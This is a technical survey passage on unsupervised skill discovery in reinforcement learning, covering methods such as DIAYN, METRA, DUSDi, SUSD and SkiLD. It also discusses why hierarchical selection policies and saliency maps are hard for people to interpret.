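Other researchers provide similar guidance by choosing the classifier's inputs. Eysenbach and colleagues, for instance, improved DIAYN's performance on the waypoint task by giving the classifier only the robot's centre of mass. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) argues that much of the work on skill discovery for simulated robots assumes, often implicitly, that skills should move the centre of mass. That assumption suits navigation, the usual test, but is less helpful for other tasks.

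The paper compares a version of DIAYN with skills trained to reach target values of the same five features, such as the height of the body and the positions of the feet. The goal-reaching skills had the higher average score on six of seven tasks for a two-legged robot, including hurdles (15.0 against 9.5) and jumping gaps (14.5 against 3.4). DIAYN scored higher at balancing a pole (840 against 790), but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. No single combination of features gave the best skills for every task.

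### Rewarding distance

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) explains why a skill can score well even when the agent stands still. Mutual information depends on how easily one can tell the skills' states apart, not on how far apart they are. METRA replaces it with a measure based on the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. This distance grows as the skills' states move apart.

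METRA needs to measure the distance between two states. It uses *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other, which doesn't depend on how the agent observes the world. Comparing images pixel by pixel would work poorly because a small camera movement can change every pixel.

In practice, METRA learns a function φ that places each state at a point in a space with few dimensions. Each skill is a direction z in that space, and its reward is the progress made in that direction:

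$$r = \left(\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)\right)^{\top} z, \qquad \left\lVert \varphi(s') - \varphi(s) \right\rVert \le 1$$

The constraint on the right applies to every pair of states one step apart, so φ cannot inflate the reward by placing neighbouring states far apart. The rewards for an episode add up to the distance between the first and last states in direction z, because the intermediate positions cancel.

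Suppose a robot can crouch within three steps. With METRA, if z has length 1, a skill that crouches and stays there for 200 steps earns at most 3, while one that keeps walking away can earn up to 200. With DIAYN, both could earn about 1.28 per step, or 256 in total, if the classifier were 90% sure of each. The space METRA learns has few dimensions, so they represent whatever lets the agent travel farthest, such as position on the floor, and leave out most details of the legs.

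Park and colleagues compared METRA with eleven earlier methods on five simulated robot tasks. Only METRA discovered varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid with camera images as input. Methods that only seek new states did poorly with complex bodies, because there are almost endless new combinations of joint angles to try. METRA's map φ also makes it easy to direct the agent from a state s to a goal state g without further training, using the direction from φ(s) to φ(g).

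METRA's map treats distance as the same in both directions, although jumping off a ledge takes less time than climbing back up. When the two times differ, METRA is limited by the shorter one, so it may undervalue places that are hard to reach. Related methods use other distances. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives larger distances to changes that are hard to produce with the agent's current skills. As the agent masters easy movements, the rewards for them shrink, and it moves on to harder ones, such as moving objects. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) also describes distances based on language, which favour skills that differ in meaning.

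*Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) argues that METRA still uses mutual information as its objective, although METRA's success had seemed to show that this objective was wrong. The paper shows that METRA's training of φ is approximately the same as maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and the steps the agent takes. It also reports that METRA's code enforces the limit on φ only on average, so individual steps can exceed it.

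The policy's reward, however, is only part of that bound. The full bound has one part that rewards movement in the direction of the current skill and another that penalises movement that would also fit other skills. METRA gives the policy only the first part. Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, Contrastive Successor Features (CSF), which trains φ on the full bound and the policy on the first part. On six tasks, it performed about as well as METRA. When they trained the policy on the full bound too, CSF failed to discover useful skills. The two papers disagree about how to describe METRA, but both found that mutual information alone did not give the policy enough incentive to explore.

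### Which policies these methods can find

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses which skills an agent would learn if it could maximise mutual information perfectly. It describes each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. In a world with three states, these shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so each policy corresponds to a point on a triangle. The achievable points form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners. The shape has no dents because any mixture of two achievable points is also achievable.

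If reward depends only on the state, a policy's return is proportional to a weighted average of its three numbers, with the rewards as weights. This average always reaches its maximum at a corner, although other points may tie. Each corner is also best for some reward, so an ideal set of skills would include a policy for every corner.

Mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's distribution of states and the average distribution across skills. To maximise it, the agent gives probability only to the policies farthest from the average, which lie at corners. Suppose the agent can stay in any of the three states and has one skill for each. Each skill's divergence from the average is ln 3, or about 1.10. A fourth skill splitting its time between two of the states would have a divergence of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the agent would never use it.

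Every skill learned this way is therefore optimal for some reward. But Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that the number of distinct skills cannot exceed the number of states, except in special cases where too many corners are equally far from the average. All the skills in use must have the same divergence from the average, and each new one adds a condition that the average has to meet. With n states, n skills are enough to fix the average completely, and any further skills duplicate the behaviour of existing ones. The agent can also learn fewer skills than there are states, as in one of their three-state examples, where it learns only two.

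There can be far more corners than distinct skills, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For the four rooms, with 104 cells and four actions, this limit is about 4 × 10⁶², compared with at most 104 distinct skills. An agent that handles a new task by picking its best existing skill will therefore fall short of the optimum for many rewards. Some newer agents don't fix their skills before they know the task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, which learns its options while pursuing the task, so its choices affect which options it discovers.

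Maximising mutual information also minimises the distance from the skills' average state distribution to the policy farthest from it. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this average is the best starting point for learning when an adversary chooses the reward. The agent's loss here is the reward it misses after adapting, plus a penalty for how far it moves from its starting distribution. They acknowledge that this adaptation is idealised, because it assumes that the agent can directly adjust how much time it spends in each state.

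The limit on distinct skills applies to agents that maximise mutual information without restriction. DIAYN's reward for randomness and a small fixed number of skills both change the solution. For example, a skill that wanders over half a gridworld isn't at a corner of the set of achievable state distributions. The analysis also gives each skill its own parameters, whereas DIAYN trains all its skills in one network. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether sharing a network reduces the number of distinct skills.

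### When skills share a network

Training one skill in a shared network changes parameters that other skills use. In *One After Another*, Shafiullah and Pinto (2022) avoid this by training skills in sequence, each in its own network, and freezing each network when its skill is finished. On a simulated four-legged robot in which a different leg broke every few episodes, their method learned better skills than DIAYN and a similar method that shared one network. It also did better in environments that never changed. But they also used a different reward, which compares each new skill directly with the earlier ones, so separate networks may account for only part of the improvement.

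Cui and colleagues isolated the effect of the network more clearly. They compared an ordinary network with two others of about the same size that each combined six smaller expert networks. In one of these two, they removed from each expert's output whatever the earlier experts had contributed. Reward rose substantially faster with this version than with either of the others, so dividing the network into experts was not enough on its own to match it. However, this result measures learning speed, and they did not test whether training one skill damaged another.

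*When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) measures such damage in a language model that learned tasks one after another. As the model trained on a third task, its score on the second fell to zero. When the researchers told it which stored skill to use, it still solved 77% to 84% of the second task's problems, depending on the training method. At that point, the model had mostly kept the skill but could no longer select it unaided. With more training on the third task, it did worse on the second task even when told which skill to use. These skills came from training on given tasks, so the result may not carry over to skills an agent discovers without reward.

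### When the learned features match the real ones

A recent theorem concerns how METRA-like methods represent the world. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the map φ recovers the real features of a state, such as a robot's position and orientation, from observations such as camera images. Features are *identifiable* if learning is certain to recover them up to some simple transformation. For CSF, Reizinger and colleagues prove that:

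$$\varphi(o) = A s$$

Here o is the observation, s is the list of true state features, and A is a fixed matrix. The proof requires the skills to point in directions that span the whole space. Each skill must tend to change the true state in its own direction, and all directions of change must be equally common across the skills. It must be possible to tell from any single change which skill produced it. Different states must produce different observations, and training must find the best possible solution.

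The matrix A can still mix features. If the true features of a car are its speed and steering angle, the learned ones might be their sum and difference. This loses no information, and someone who knew the true values could work out A and undo the mixing. Without those values, we are left with two features that don't correspond to anything a person would name.

The reward doesn't favour unmixed features either. CSF draws its skill directions uniformly from a sphere, so rotating φ and the skills together leaves the average reward unchanged. One axis of the skill variable could therefore change both speed and steering, much as one bit flipped both switches.

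Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated robots by finding the matrix that best converted the learned features into the true ones. The match was strong when the agent observed the state directly. With camera images, it was still strong for the features but only moderate for changes in them. Agents with a small fixed set of skills explored less and recovered the features less well, as the theorem suggests. The skills still worked well on new tasks even when the map had too few dimensions to recover the state, so an agent can have useful skills without representing its state accurately.

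It is uncertain how often the theorem's assumptions hold. Reizinger and colleagues cite measurements by Zheng and colleagues to support the assumptions about how states change, but those measurements describe the learned features of one simulated robot, and the theorem's assumptions are about the true features.

Reizinger and colleagues also prove that skills can't be distinct if they all choose actions completely at random, so they warn against rewarding randomness too strongly. This result is compatible with DIAYN's approach because DIAYN gives randomness a small weight and also requires the classifier to recognise each skill.

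## Methods that make each skill change one thing

In an environment with two switches, DIAYN gives the same reward whether each bit of the skill variable controls its own switch or one bit flips both. Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery (DUSDi), a method by Hu and colleagues, changes the objective to give a higher reward for separate control. It requires someone to list the state factors first, such as a car's speed, steering and headlights.

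### How DUSDi works

The designer splits the state into N factors and gives each factor i its own *skill component* zⁱ, a part of the skill variable that takes one of k values. During training, the agent draws each component independently at random. One shared policy receives all the components, so a driving agent can change its headlights while holding the speed and steering components fixed. Three components with five values each give 125 skills.

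The agent maximises:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\, I(S^i; Z^i) - \lambda\, I(S^{\neg i}; Z^i)\right]$$

The first term is the information that factor i gives about its own component. The second term penalizes information about that component in all the other factors together, written S^¬i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the two-switch example, the first policy gives each bit its own switch. Each switch provides 1 bit of information about its bit and none about the other, so the policy scores 2 bits. Under the second policy, switch two copies bit two, which again provides 1 bit, but switch one is on when the bits differ. This happens half the time whatever bit one is, so switch one on its own reveals nothing about bit one, and the policy scores only 1 bit. The objective also fixes which bit goes with which switch. Of the 24 ways to match skills to switch patterns, four score 2 bits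 and the rest score at most 1.

The penalty is zero under both policies, so only the first term distinguishes them. The penalty matters when one factor can carry information about several components. Suppose dials with four positions replace the switches, and the agent always turns both dials to the same position, a different one for each skill. Both bits can then be read from either dial. The first terms still add up to 2 bits, although changing either bit changes the position of both dials. The penalty subtracts 2λ, so with λ = 0.1, the value Hu and colleagues use, the score falls to 1.8.

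As in DIAYN, classifiers stand in for the exact probabilities. Each component has one classifier that sees only its own factor and another that sees only the other factors. The reward for component i at each step is:

$$r^i = \log q_\phi^i(z^i \mid s^i) - \lambda \log q_\psi^i(z^i \mid s^{\neg i})$$

With five values per component, a classifier that guesses at chance gives the correct value a probability of 0.2. For λ = 0.1, the reward depends on the two classifiers as follows:

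| Probability from the component's own factor | Probability from the other factors | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.45 |

The agent's reward falls by 0.15 when it causes side effects on other factors and by 1.5 when it loses control of the intended factor. Hu and colleagues keep λ, the weight on the side-effect penalty, below 1 because some factors can only be moved through others. If a robot has to push a ball with a stick, the stick's position may reveal as much about the ball's component as the ball does. With λ = 1, the reward and the penalty would then cancel, and the agent would gain nothing by pushing the ball.

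A classifier gives a lower bound on mutual information, which is appropriate for the first term. The penalty should use an upper bound instead, because a poorly trained classifier may miss side effects. Hu and colleagues use the lower bound anyway because upper bounds are difficult to compute.

With N components, the total reward contains 2N terms, and their sum can be so noisy that a single value function learns slowly. DUSDi therefore learns a separate value function Qⁱ for each component, using only rⁱ, and adds them up to train the policy. The total is still correct because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Learning separate value functions clearly improved how accurately the classifiers could identify the components in two more complex domains, but made little difference in a simple domain with three factors.

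### Measuring the separation

Hu and colleagues measured separation in three domains. In 2D Gunner, an agent moves about a plane, collects ammunition and shoots at targets. In Multi-Particle, one controller moves ten agents, each of which can use only its own station. In iGibson, a simulated household robot drives around a room, looks at objects and points a remote control at appliances.

They used a score that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018 for learned representations. The agent runs for 100,000 steps, drawing a new skill every 50 steps. A model then learns to predict each state factor from the skill components, and the researchers record how important each component is to each prediction. Dividing a component's importance for factor j by its total importance gives a share P_ij. The component's score is:

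$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{N} P_{ij} \log_N P_{ij}$$

A component scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score averages the component scores, giving more weight to components with more total importance. In a domain with three factors, a component with 97% of its importance on one factor and the rest split evenly between the other two would score about 0.86.

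The comparison method was a multi-channel DIAYN, which has the same separate components but receives reward for information about the state as a whole. The last two columns below show how accurately the skill variable predicts the states that the agent visits:

| Domain | Separation, DUSDi | Separation, multi-channel DIAYN | Predictability, DUSDi | Predictability, multi-channel DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
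| 2D Gunner | 0.864 | 0.016 | 0.897 | 0.821 |
| Multi-Particle | 0.705 | 0.002 | 0.849 | 0.791 |
| iGibson | 0.833 | 0.017 | 0.854 | 0.752 |

These are averages over three training runs. The DIAYN skills were almost as predictable as the others, but each component of the skill variable affected nearly everything. Splitting the variable into components therefore achieves almost nothing unless the reward treats them separately. However, DUSDi maximises something close to the separation score, so a high score mainly confirms that the training worked, and a different test is needed to show whether the skills are useful.

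### Using the separated skills

For that test, the agents trained for 4 million steps without a task reward. Hu and colleagues then froze the skills and trained a selection policy to choose a new setting every 50 steps. They compared DUSDi with eight other methods on 13 tasks in four environments, with three runs for each. In the three domains above, DUSDi learned faster than DIAYN and reached higher returns. It also beat METRA on most tasks, although it used the simpler DIAYN-style reward.

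The fourth environment was a simulated two-legged walker, where DUSDi did about as well as earlier methods. The two tasks were to run at a given speed and to reach goal positions. Both mainly require moving the centre of mass, so the agent gains little from controlling several factors independently. Hu and colleagues expected this result and included the walker to check that DUSDi still worked there.

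They attribute the gains elsewhere to exploration that needs fewer trials. If the skill variable is a single number with kᴺ values, the agent may have to try them all to find the right one. If it is split into N components that have k values each and act independently, k trials are enough, because each trial tests one value of every component. In 2D Gunner, that is 5 trials instead of 125. If the effect of one component depends on one other factor, as when a hand moves a computer mouse, the agent needs to try pairs of values, which takes 25 trials. These figures assume that the agent knows which components are independent and can infer the effects of new combinations. An ordinary selection policy has to learn this from experience.

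The task results don't show how much of the gain comes from separation. In these tests, DIAYN's skill variable was a single number, while DUSDi's had several components, so the selection policy may have benefited just from choosing several small numbers instead of one large one. In Multi-Particle, DUSDi also had 5¹⁰ possible skills (about 9.8 million), while DIAYN had 4,096 because it couldn't have learned so many. Multi-channel DIAYN would have been a closer comparison, but Hu and colleagues used it only for the separation score.

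### The same side effect every time

*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) illustrates a loophole in DUSDi's penalty with a robot arm near a cup of coffee. Suppose every setting of the gripper's component knocks the cup over. The fallen cup then does not reveal which setting is running, so the mutual information and the penalty are both zero. If only some settings knock it over, the agent can lower the penalty by knocking it over with every setting. The separation score would not detect this either, since a model can predict the fallen cup without knowing the skill.

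Colaço Carr and colleagues instead penalise the change itself. Each skill has one or more target factors, and the reward is:

$$r = \sum_{i \in \text{targets}} r_i - \ell(s_0, s_T)$$

Here rᵢ is the reward from an existing method, such as DIAYN, applied only to factor i. The penalty ℓ grows with how much the non-target factors change between the start of the skill, s₀, and the end, s_T. A skill that always spills the coffee is now penalized each time it runs.

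The tests used three gridworlds, with 16 skills per agent and one target for each skill. The first was the four rooms with a tool to collect in each room. Chains of focused skills reached about three times as many states as equally long chains of ordinary skills, and chains of DUSDi skills reached about as many as chains of focused skills. Controlling the tools separately was enough for exploration here, and the loophole did no harm.

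It did in the other two gridworlds. In ForageWorld, the agent has to collect resources without trampling plants, but DUSDi's collecting skills trampled nearby plants. In MudWorld, the agent can't reach the treasure without getting muddy, and it must leave mud on fewer than five cells. Over 50 training runs per method, only agents with focused skills could reach the treasure within that limit. When Colaço Carr and colleagues removed the penalty, those agents failed too.

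They also trained selection policies on an incomplete reward that ignored trampled plants or muddy cells. Agents with focused skills mostly avoided this damage because none of their skills caused much of it. Agents without focused skills earned the incomplete reward but also caused the damage.

The penalty can make skills less efficient. When a skill targets a tool, the agent's position is a non-target factor, so the agent learned to fetch the tool and walk back to where it started. This skill is easy to describe, but the walk back wastes steps if the next task is near the tool. Because each skill has only one target, the agent also cannot control several factors at once, as it can with DUSDi. The gridworlds were small enough for the agent to store a separate value for each state, and Colaço Carr and colleagues leave larger environments to future work.

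### Moving every factor further

DUSDi relies on mutual information, so it shares DIAYN's weakness that small differences can earn full reward. METRA avoids this, but its map mostly represents whatever is easiest to move. In a kitchen, this would be the robot's arm, not the butter. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *SUSD*, combine the two approaches by giving each factor its own map φᵢ and its own skill direction zⁱ:

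$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \left(\varphi_i(s'^i) - \varphi_i(s^i)\right)^{\top} z^i, \qquad w_i = \sqrt{-\log q(s'^i \mid s)}$$

The weight wᵢ applies the idea behind controllability-aware skill discovery, described earlier, to each factor separately. It comes from a model q that predicts each factor's next value. If q predicts the arm well but the butter badly, the agent gets more reward for moving the butter than for moving the arm.

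In a simulated kitchen with seven factors, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah switched to a random skill every 50 steps and counted how often the robot happened to meet the conditions of four tasks. The figures are averages over eight runs of 10,000 steps, with one point for each step on which the condition held:

| Condition | SUSD | DUSDi | METRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter in the pot | 39.9 | 0 | 0 |
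| Meatball in the pot | 58.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pot on the stove | 20.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Pot on its target | 13.8 | 0 | 0 |

Even the best of these results amounts to about 0.6% of the steps, and the results varied widely between runs. But a selection policy can't learn if it never receives a reward, so even rare rewards matter. With a trained selection policy, SUSD also generally did better than DUSDi in the kitchen and in Multi-Particle, over three runs per task. It was only competitive for a simulated ant and cheetah, which have just one factor each.

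SUSD's reward has no separate penalty for side effects, so disturbing another factor lowers the agent's reward only if it interferes with the direction chosen for that factor. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah did not report the separation score that Hu and colleagues used, so their results are evidence that SUSD's skills do more but don't show that each component affects only one thing.

Other researchers build on DUSDi more directly. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) lets the designer choose a different objective for each factor, such as mutual information for one and distance for another. *SLAC* (2025) uses DUSDi's objective to learn a set of separate controls in simulation. A real robot then uses these controls as its actions when it learns its tasks.

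### Where the factors come from

All these methods start from a list of factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on how well an agent can find such factors from observations alone.

Suppose a few independent factors, such as speed and steering angle, produce everything the learner observes. By the theorem, there are infinitely many other sets of independent factors that have exactly the same distribution but in which each factor depends on all the original ones. Every set can account for the same observations, so no amount of data favours the original.

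The proof constructs these alternatives by first rescaling each factor to follow a bell curve. Points whose two coordinates follow independent bell curves of equal width form a round cloud, which keeps its shape when rotated. After a 45-degree rotation, the new coordinates mix the rescaled speed and steering, one proportional to their sum and the other to their difference, but they are still independent and still follow bell curves. Undoing the rescaling then restores the original distribution.

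A learner can still separate factors under the theorem, but it needs assumptions about the model or the data to prefer one set of factors over another. Hu and colleagues cite the theorem against an earlier method that tried to separate the parts of the skill variable without a list of factors. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that acts, which has some extra evidence, for instance if one of its actions affects only the headlights.

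DUSDi relies on its designer's assumptions about what the factors are. To use it with camera images of Multi-Particle, Hu and colleagues first trained a separate network to divide each image into objects. DUSDi then did about as well on two tasks as it had with the original list of factors. With images, the assumption is built into the separate network instead, which works well when the useful factors are objects.

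The choice of factors affects the results. In 2D Gunner, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah got the best performance from SUSD with three factors: the agent, the ammunition and the target. Performance fell when they merged the agent with the ammunition or when they randomly split the agent's state into two factors. In Multi-Particle, treating each agent and its station as one factor worked better than treating them separately. They chose this grouping because they knew each agent would have to use its station. They also argue that Hu and colleagues chose DUSDi's factors with the later tasks in mind. If so, some of the benefit of separating factors comes from what the designer already knows about the tasks.

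### Skills that bring objects together

Many useful actions involve more than one object. A robot that can move a hammer and a nail separately may still never hit the nail with the hammer. *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines skills by *interactions*, in which one factor influences another.

Their skill variable has two parts. The first is a table of which factors should influence which. For example, soaking a rag is represented as "the sink and the rag affect the rag". The second is a number, like DIAYN's skill variable, that varies how the agent produces the same interaction, such as where it hammers a nail. The agent earns reward only while the interactions match the table, and the reward is larger when a classifier can recognise the number.

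To detect an interaction, the agent learns a model that predicts each factor's next value, then compares the model's predictions with and without information about another factor. Suppose the model predicts a 90% chance that the rag will become wet when given the sink's position, and 5% without it. The sink matters for that step, so the agent records an interaction. It would record none while the rag is on the floor across the room.

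With six factors, the table has 42 yes-or-no entries and about 4.4 trillion combinations, most of which can't occur. During skill learning, a higher policy therefore picks only from combinations the agent has already seen, and it gets more reward for leading the agent to rare ones. Each new skill makes more interactions possible. For example, an agent that has learned to pick up the rag may then happen to soak it.

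Wang and colleagues tested SkiLD on ten household tasks, with five runs for each. SkiLD did better than the other methods on nine. It was the only one with any success on the two hardest, cleaning a dirty rag and cutting a peach, though it was far from mastering either. In the car-cleaning environment, SkiLD learned to soak the rag and wipe the car with it, while DIAYN and a distance-based method learned only skills that handle one object at a time, such as picking up the soap.

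The comparison did not include DUSDi, so it doesn't show how much interactions add beyond controlling each object separately. SkiLD also needs a list of factors and an accurate way to detect interactions. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah left SkiLD out of their tests because they found it limited to environments with small state spaces and few actions.

### Combining skills by their values

Separate skills are more useful if the agent can pursue several at once. To allow this, DUSDi trains one policy on all combinations of its skill components. *The Option Keyboard* (2021, first published in 2019) instead learns a few basic skills, or "keys", and combines them into "chords" without further training.

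Each basic skill has its own reward, such as one for food and one for water. The agent learns how much of *every* reward each skill would collect, including the rewards it wasn't trained for. The selection policy then chooses a weight w_j for each reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest combined value under any of the basic skills:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{i} \sum_{j} w_j\, Q_j^{i}(s,a)$$

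Q_jⁱ(s, a) is the amount of reward j that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows skill i. Suppose going left leads to food worth 1, going right leads to water worth 1, and going up leads to a place with both, each worth 0.7. The food skill alone goes left and the water skill alone goes right. With a weight of 1 on each reward, going up has a value of 1.4 and the other two actions have a value of 1, so the agent goes up, which neither skill would do alone. Averaging the movements of the two skills would instead leave the agent where it was. With a weight of 1 on food and −1 on water, the agent goes left, because the water above would cancel the value of the food there.

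The method needs a value function for every pair of skill and reward, so ten skills, each with its own reward, require 100. It also needs good basic skills. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) notes that previous results with the keyboard relied on handcrafted skills. The paper replaces these with skills the agent can discover for itself, using a spectral method of the kind described earlier.

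Matthews and colleagues also let the selection policy weight several rewards, but they train the lower-level policy on the mixtures, so a reward function doesn't have to produce sensible behaviour by itself. One of theirs rewards the agent for climbing back up the dungeon. This would be a poor goal for a whole game of NetHack, but one branch of the dungeon can be reached only by an upward staircase, and their agent found that branch about twice as often as the next best agent. Adding reward functions generally helped their agent but lowered the performance of an agent that could pursue only one at a time. However, each choice by their selection policy is a list of five weights, which is harder to read than the name of an option.

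## Why the selection policy is hard to inspect

Suppose a simulated robot with eight joints walks for 500 steps. A complete record of its actions contains 4,000 numbers, and nobody could follow the robot's behaviour by reading them. If a selection policy picks a skill every 50 steps, its record contains only ten choices, such as 3, 3, 7, 7, 7, 1, 4, 4, 2, 2. A person can read this record in a few seconds and still not know what skill 7 does or why the policy picked it. Emunds and colleagues make the same point about hierarchical agents in general, that the hierarchy shows which skill is active but not the decision process behind it.

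### Where the opacity comes from

The selection policy is hard to inspect partly because the option numbers are arbitrary. If someone swapped the policies stored as options 3 and 7, and swapped the selection policy's outputs to match, the agent would make exactly the same moves. Eight options can be numbered in 8! = 40,320 ways, all of which produce the same behaviour. An agent's numbering is an accident of training, so you can't infer what option 3 does in one agent from what it does in another, or in the same agent retrained from scratch.

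An observer can name the options by watching them run, but a name may not fit an option's behavior in states the observer didn't see. An option that looks like "go right" in one room may do something else in the next. Some options may not suit any short name, because the task reward doesn't determine how options divide the work.

Even when options have good names, the reason for choosing one depends partly on how it behaves. A selection policy that learns by Q-learning compares a single value for each option, which combines the reward the option will collect, how long it will take, where it will stop and what the agent will do afterwards. With γ = 0.9, an option that takes four steps to reach a state worth 1 has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. An option that takes two steps to reach a state worth 0.81 has the same value, and the policy stores only that value, so inspecting it doesn't reveal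 how the two options differ.

Suppose an agent in the upper-left room leaves by the lower door although the right-hand door is closer to the goal. The lower route may be better, or the agent may have learned the right-hand option so badly that it usually gets stuck. We can't tell which from the selection policy alone. An agent that plans with option models is easier to inspect, because it has separate predictions of each option's reward and end state. Most of the agents described in the last few sections don't have such models.

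Overlapping skills also make it hard to tell why the policy chose one option over another. Suppose two options do nearly the same thing in some state, and their true values are 0.65 and 0.64. If the estimate of each value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the worse option will have the higher estimate about 36% of the time. The agent loses only 0.01 when this happens, so training puts little pressure on the policy to correct it. If the values were 0.65 and 0.40, the order would almost never change. A policy that always takes the highest estimate produces the same output, "option 3", in both cases, so the output doesn't show whether option 3 was clearly better than option 5 or whether noise may have decided the choice. Recording the estimated values of the rejected options along with each choice would at least separate close calls from clear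 ones, although the estimates can also be badly wrong, as they were for the broken options that Liu and Jing studied.

Finally, many selection policies output a vector instead of the number of one option in a list. An observer can give each of eight options a name, but if a skill variable consists of eight continuous numbers and the observer distinguishes just five levels of each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations to name. The observer also can't just name each of the eight numbers separately, because most training methods allow the numbers' effects to be entangled.

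### What a short record is good for

The record of choices still has some value, and some researchers consider hierarchy one of the better ways to build agents that people can supervise. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists hierarchical policies as a kind of interpretable policy. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that hierarchical policies match the way people break up tasks and let an observer watch how the higher level schedules the lower one.

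Klissarov and colleagues connect this to alignment. As agents take on higher-stakes work, people will need to check their decisions. A person who can follow a plan in steps such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" can also correct it at that level. A record of these steps also shows when the agent made its decisions, which a list of joint movements does not. An overseer could pause the agent at those moments or test a suspicious skill by itself.

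This argument depends on the skills having accurate names, as they do in the examples of stairs and floors. Klissarov and colleagues also compare hierarchy to layers of abstraction in software, which can show a programmer the broad picture while hiding important details. The 2022 review *Explainability in reinforcement learning* finds that several hierarchical methods can explain the agent's current goal but not its policy as a whole. An observer who knows that the robot is heading for the stairs still can't say what it would do if the stairs were blocked.

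### Success rates and heat maps

Other methods leave the agent as it is and try to explain its choices after training. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, used records of past success. Their agent is a spaceship on a 10-by-10 grid that must get away from a group of black holes, collect a shield and then enter a wormhole. For every move in every cell, the agent counts how often it has made that move, T_t, and how often it made it in an episode that reached the goal, T_s. The estimated probability of success is:

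$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

A template turns the result into a sentence. When asked why it didn't go left, the agent answers that it would have a 25% chance of escaping the black holes by going left and a 60% chance by going down.

These sentences are easy to understand, but the percentages describe the agent during training, when it often moved at random. After the move down in this example, the ship is one cell from safety with a black hole on either side. Moves in this grid always succeed, so an agent that followed the best route it had learned would escape every time. The 60% reflects random moves into the holes.

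To explain the mission as a whole, Muñoz and colleagues average the probabilities for the three tasks. None of the averages is 100%, which they interpret as a sign that no single move guarantees getting home. But a move's average can reach 100% only if the move is certain to succeed in all three tasks, so a move that guarantees success in one task will usually average less than 100%.

The method also doesn't explain a selection policy, because the researchers fixed the order of the three tasks and the agent only chose moves within them. One could extend it by counting successes for each option instead of each move. A user might then learn that option 3 led to success in 65% of runs and option 5 in 64%, but would still not know which features of the state led the policy to choose one of them.

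In *Dot-to-Dot*, Beyret, Shafti and Faisal (2019) examined the selection policy. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a table, and the selection policy gives it an intermediate position, or subgoal, to aim for. They divided the table into a grid, computed the policy's value for a subgoal in each cell, and plotted the results as a heat map. After one round of training, the values were nearly equal everywhere. By the end of training, they covered a much wider range, and the highest were about midway between the cube and its target.

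A map like this avoids two of the problems above. A position on a table needs no name, and the viewer can see how much better the chosen subgoal is than the alternatives. This works because only two dimensions of the subgoals matter. In a harder task, where a robot hand had to rotate a block, the researchers found it more difficult to tell whether the subgoals made sense. In their example, the hand missed its first subgoal but still reached the final orientation, so a record of the subgoals would have been a poor guide to how the block moved. The heat maps also cover only one arrangement of cube and target, and that the agent had learned "a notion of distance" is the researchers' interpretation of them.

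### Saliency maps and the case against them

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. A common way to make one is to blur a small region, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the image. The same technique could show which parts of the screen affect a selection policy's choice. *Visualizing And Understanding Atari Agents* introduced such maps for game-playing agents and reports that they helped non-experts reason about the agents.

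In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked 90 papers and found 11 that cited saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims, only three of which came with any further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

The researchers then tested three of their own claims by changing the game and drawing new maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through it. The tunnel lights up on the map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright spot should follow the tunnel when the researchers move it sideways. Instead, the spot faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not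 restore the pattern. The agent's response apparently depended on location as well as on the tunnel.

In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, for example by freezing it or setting it to random numbers. All four lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, while the maps stayed much the same. So the score did affect the agent, but nobody could have used the maps to predict which changes would hurt it. The researchers also tested a third claim, that enemies become more salient as they get closer to the player. Moving enemies towards and away from the player had almost no effect on their salience.

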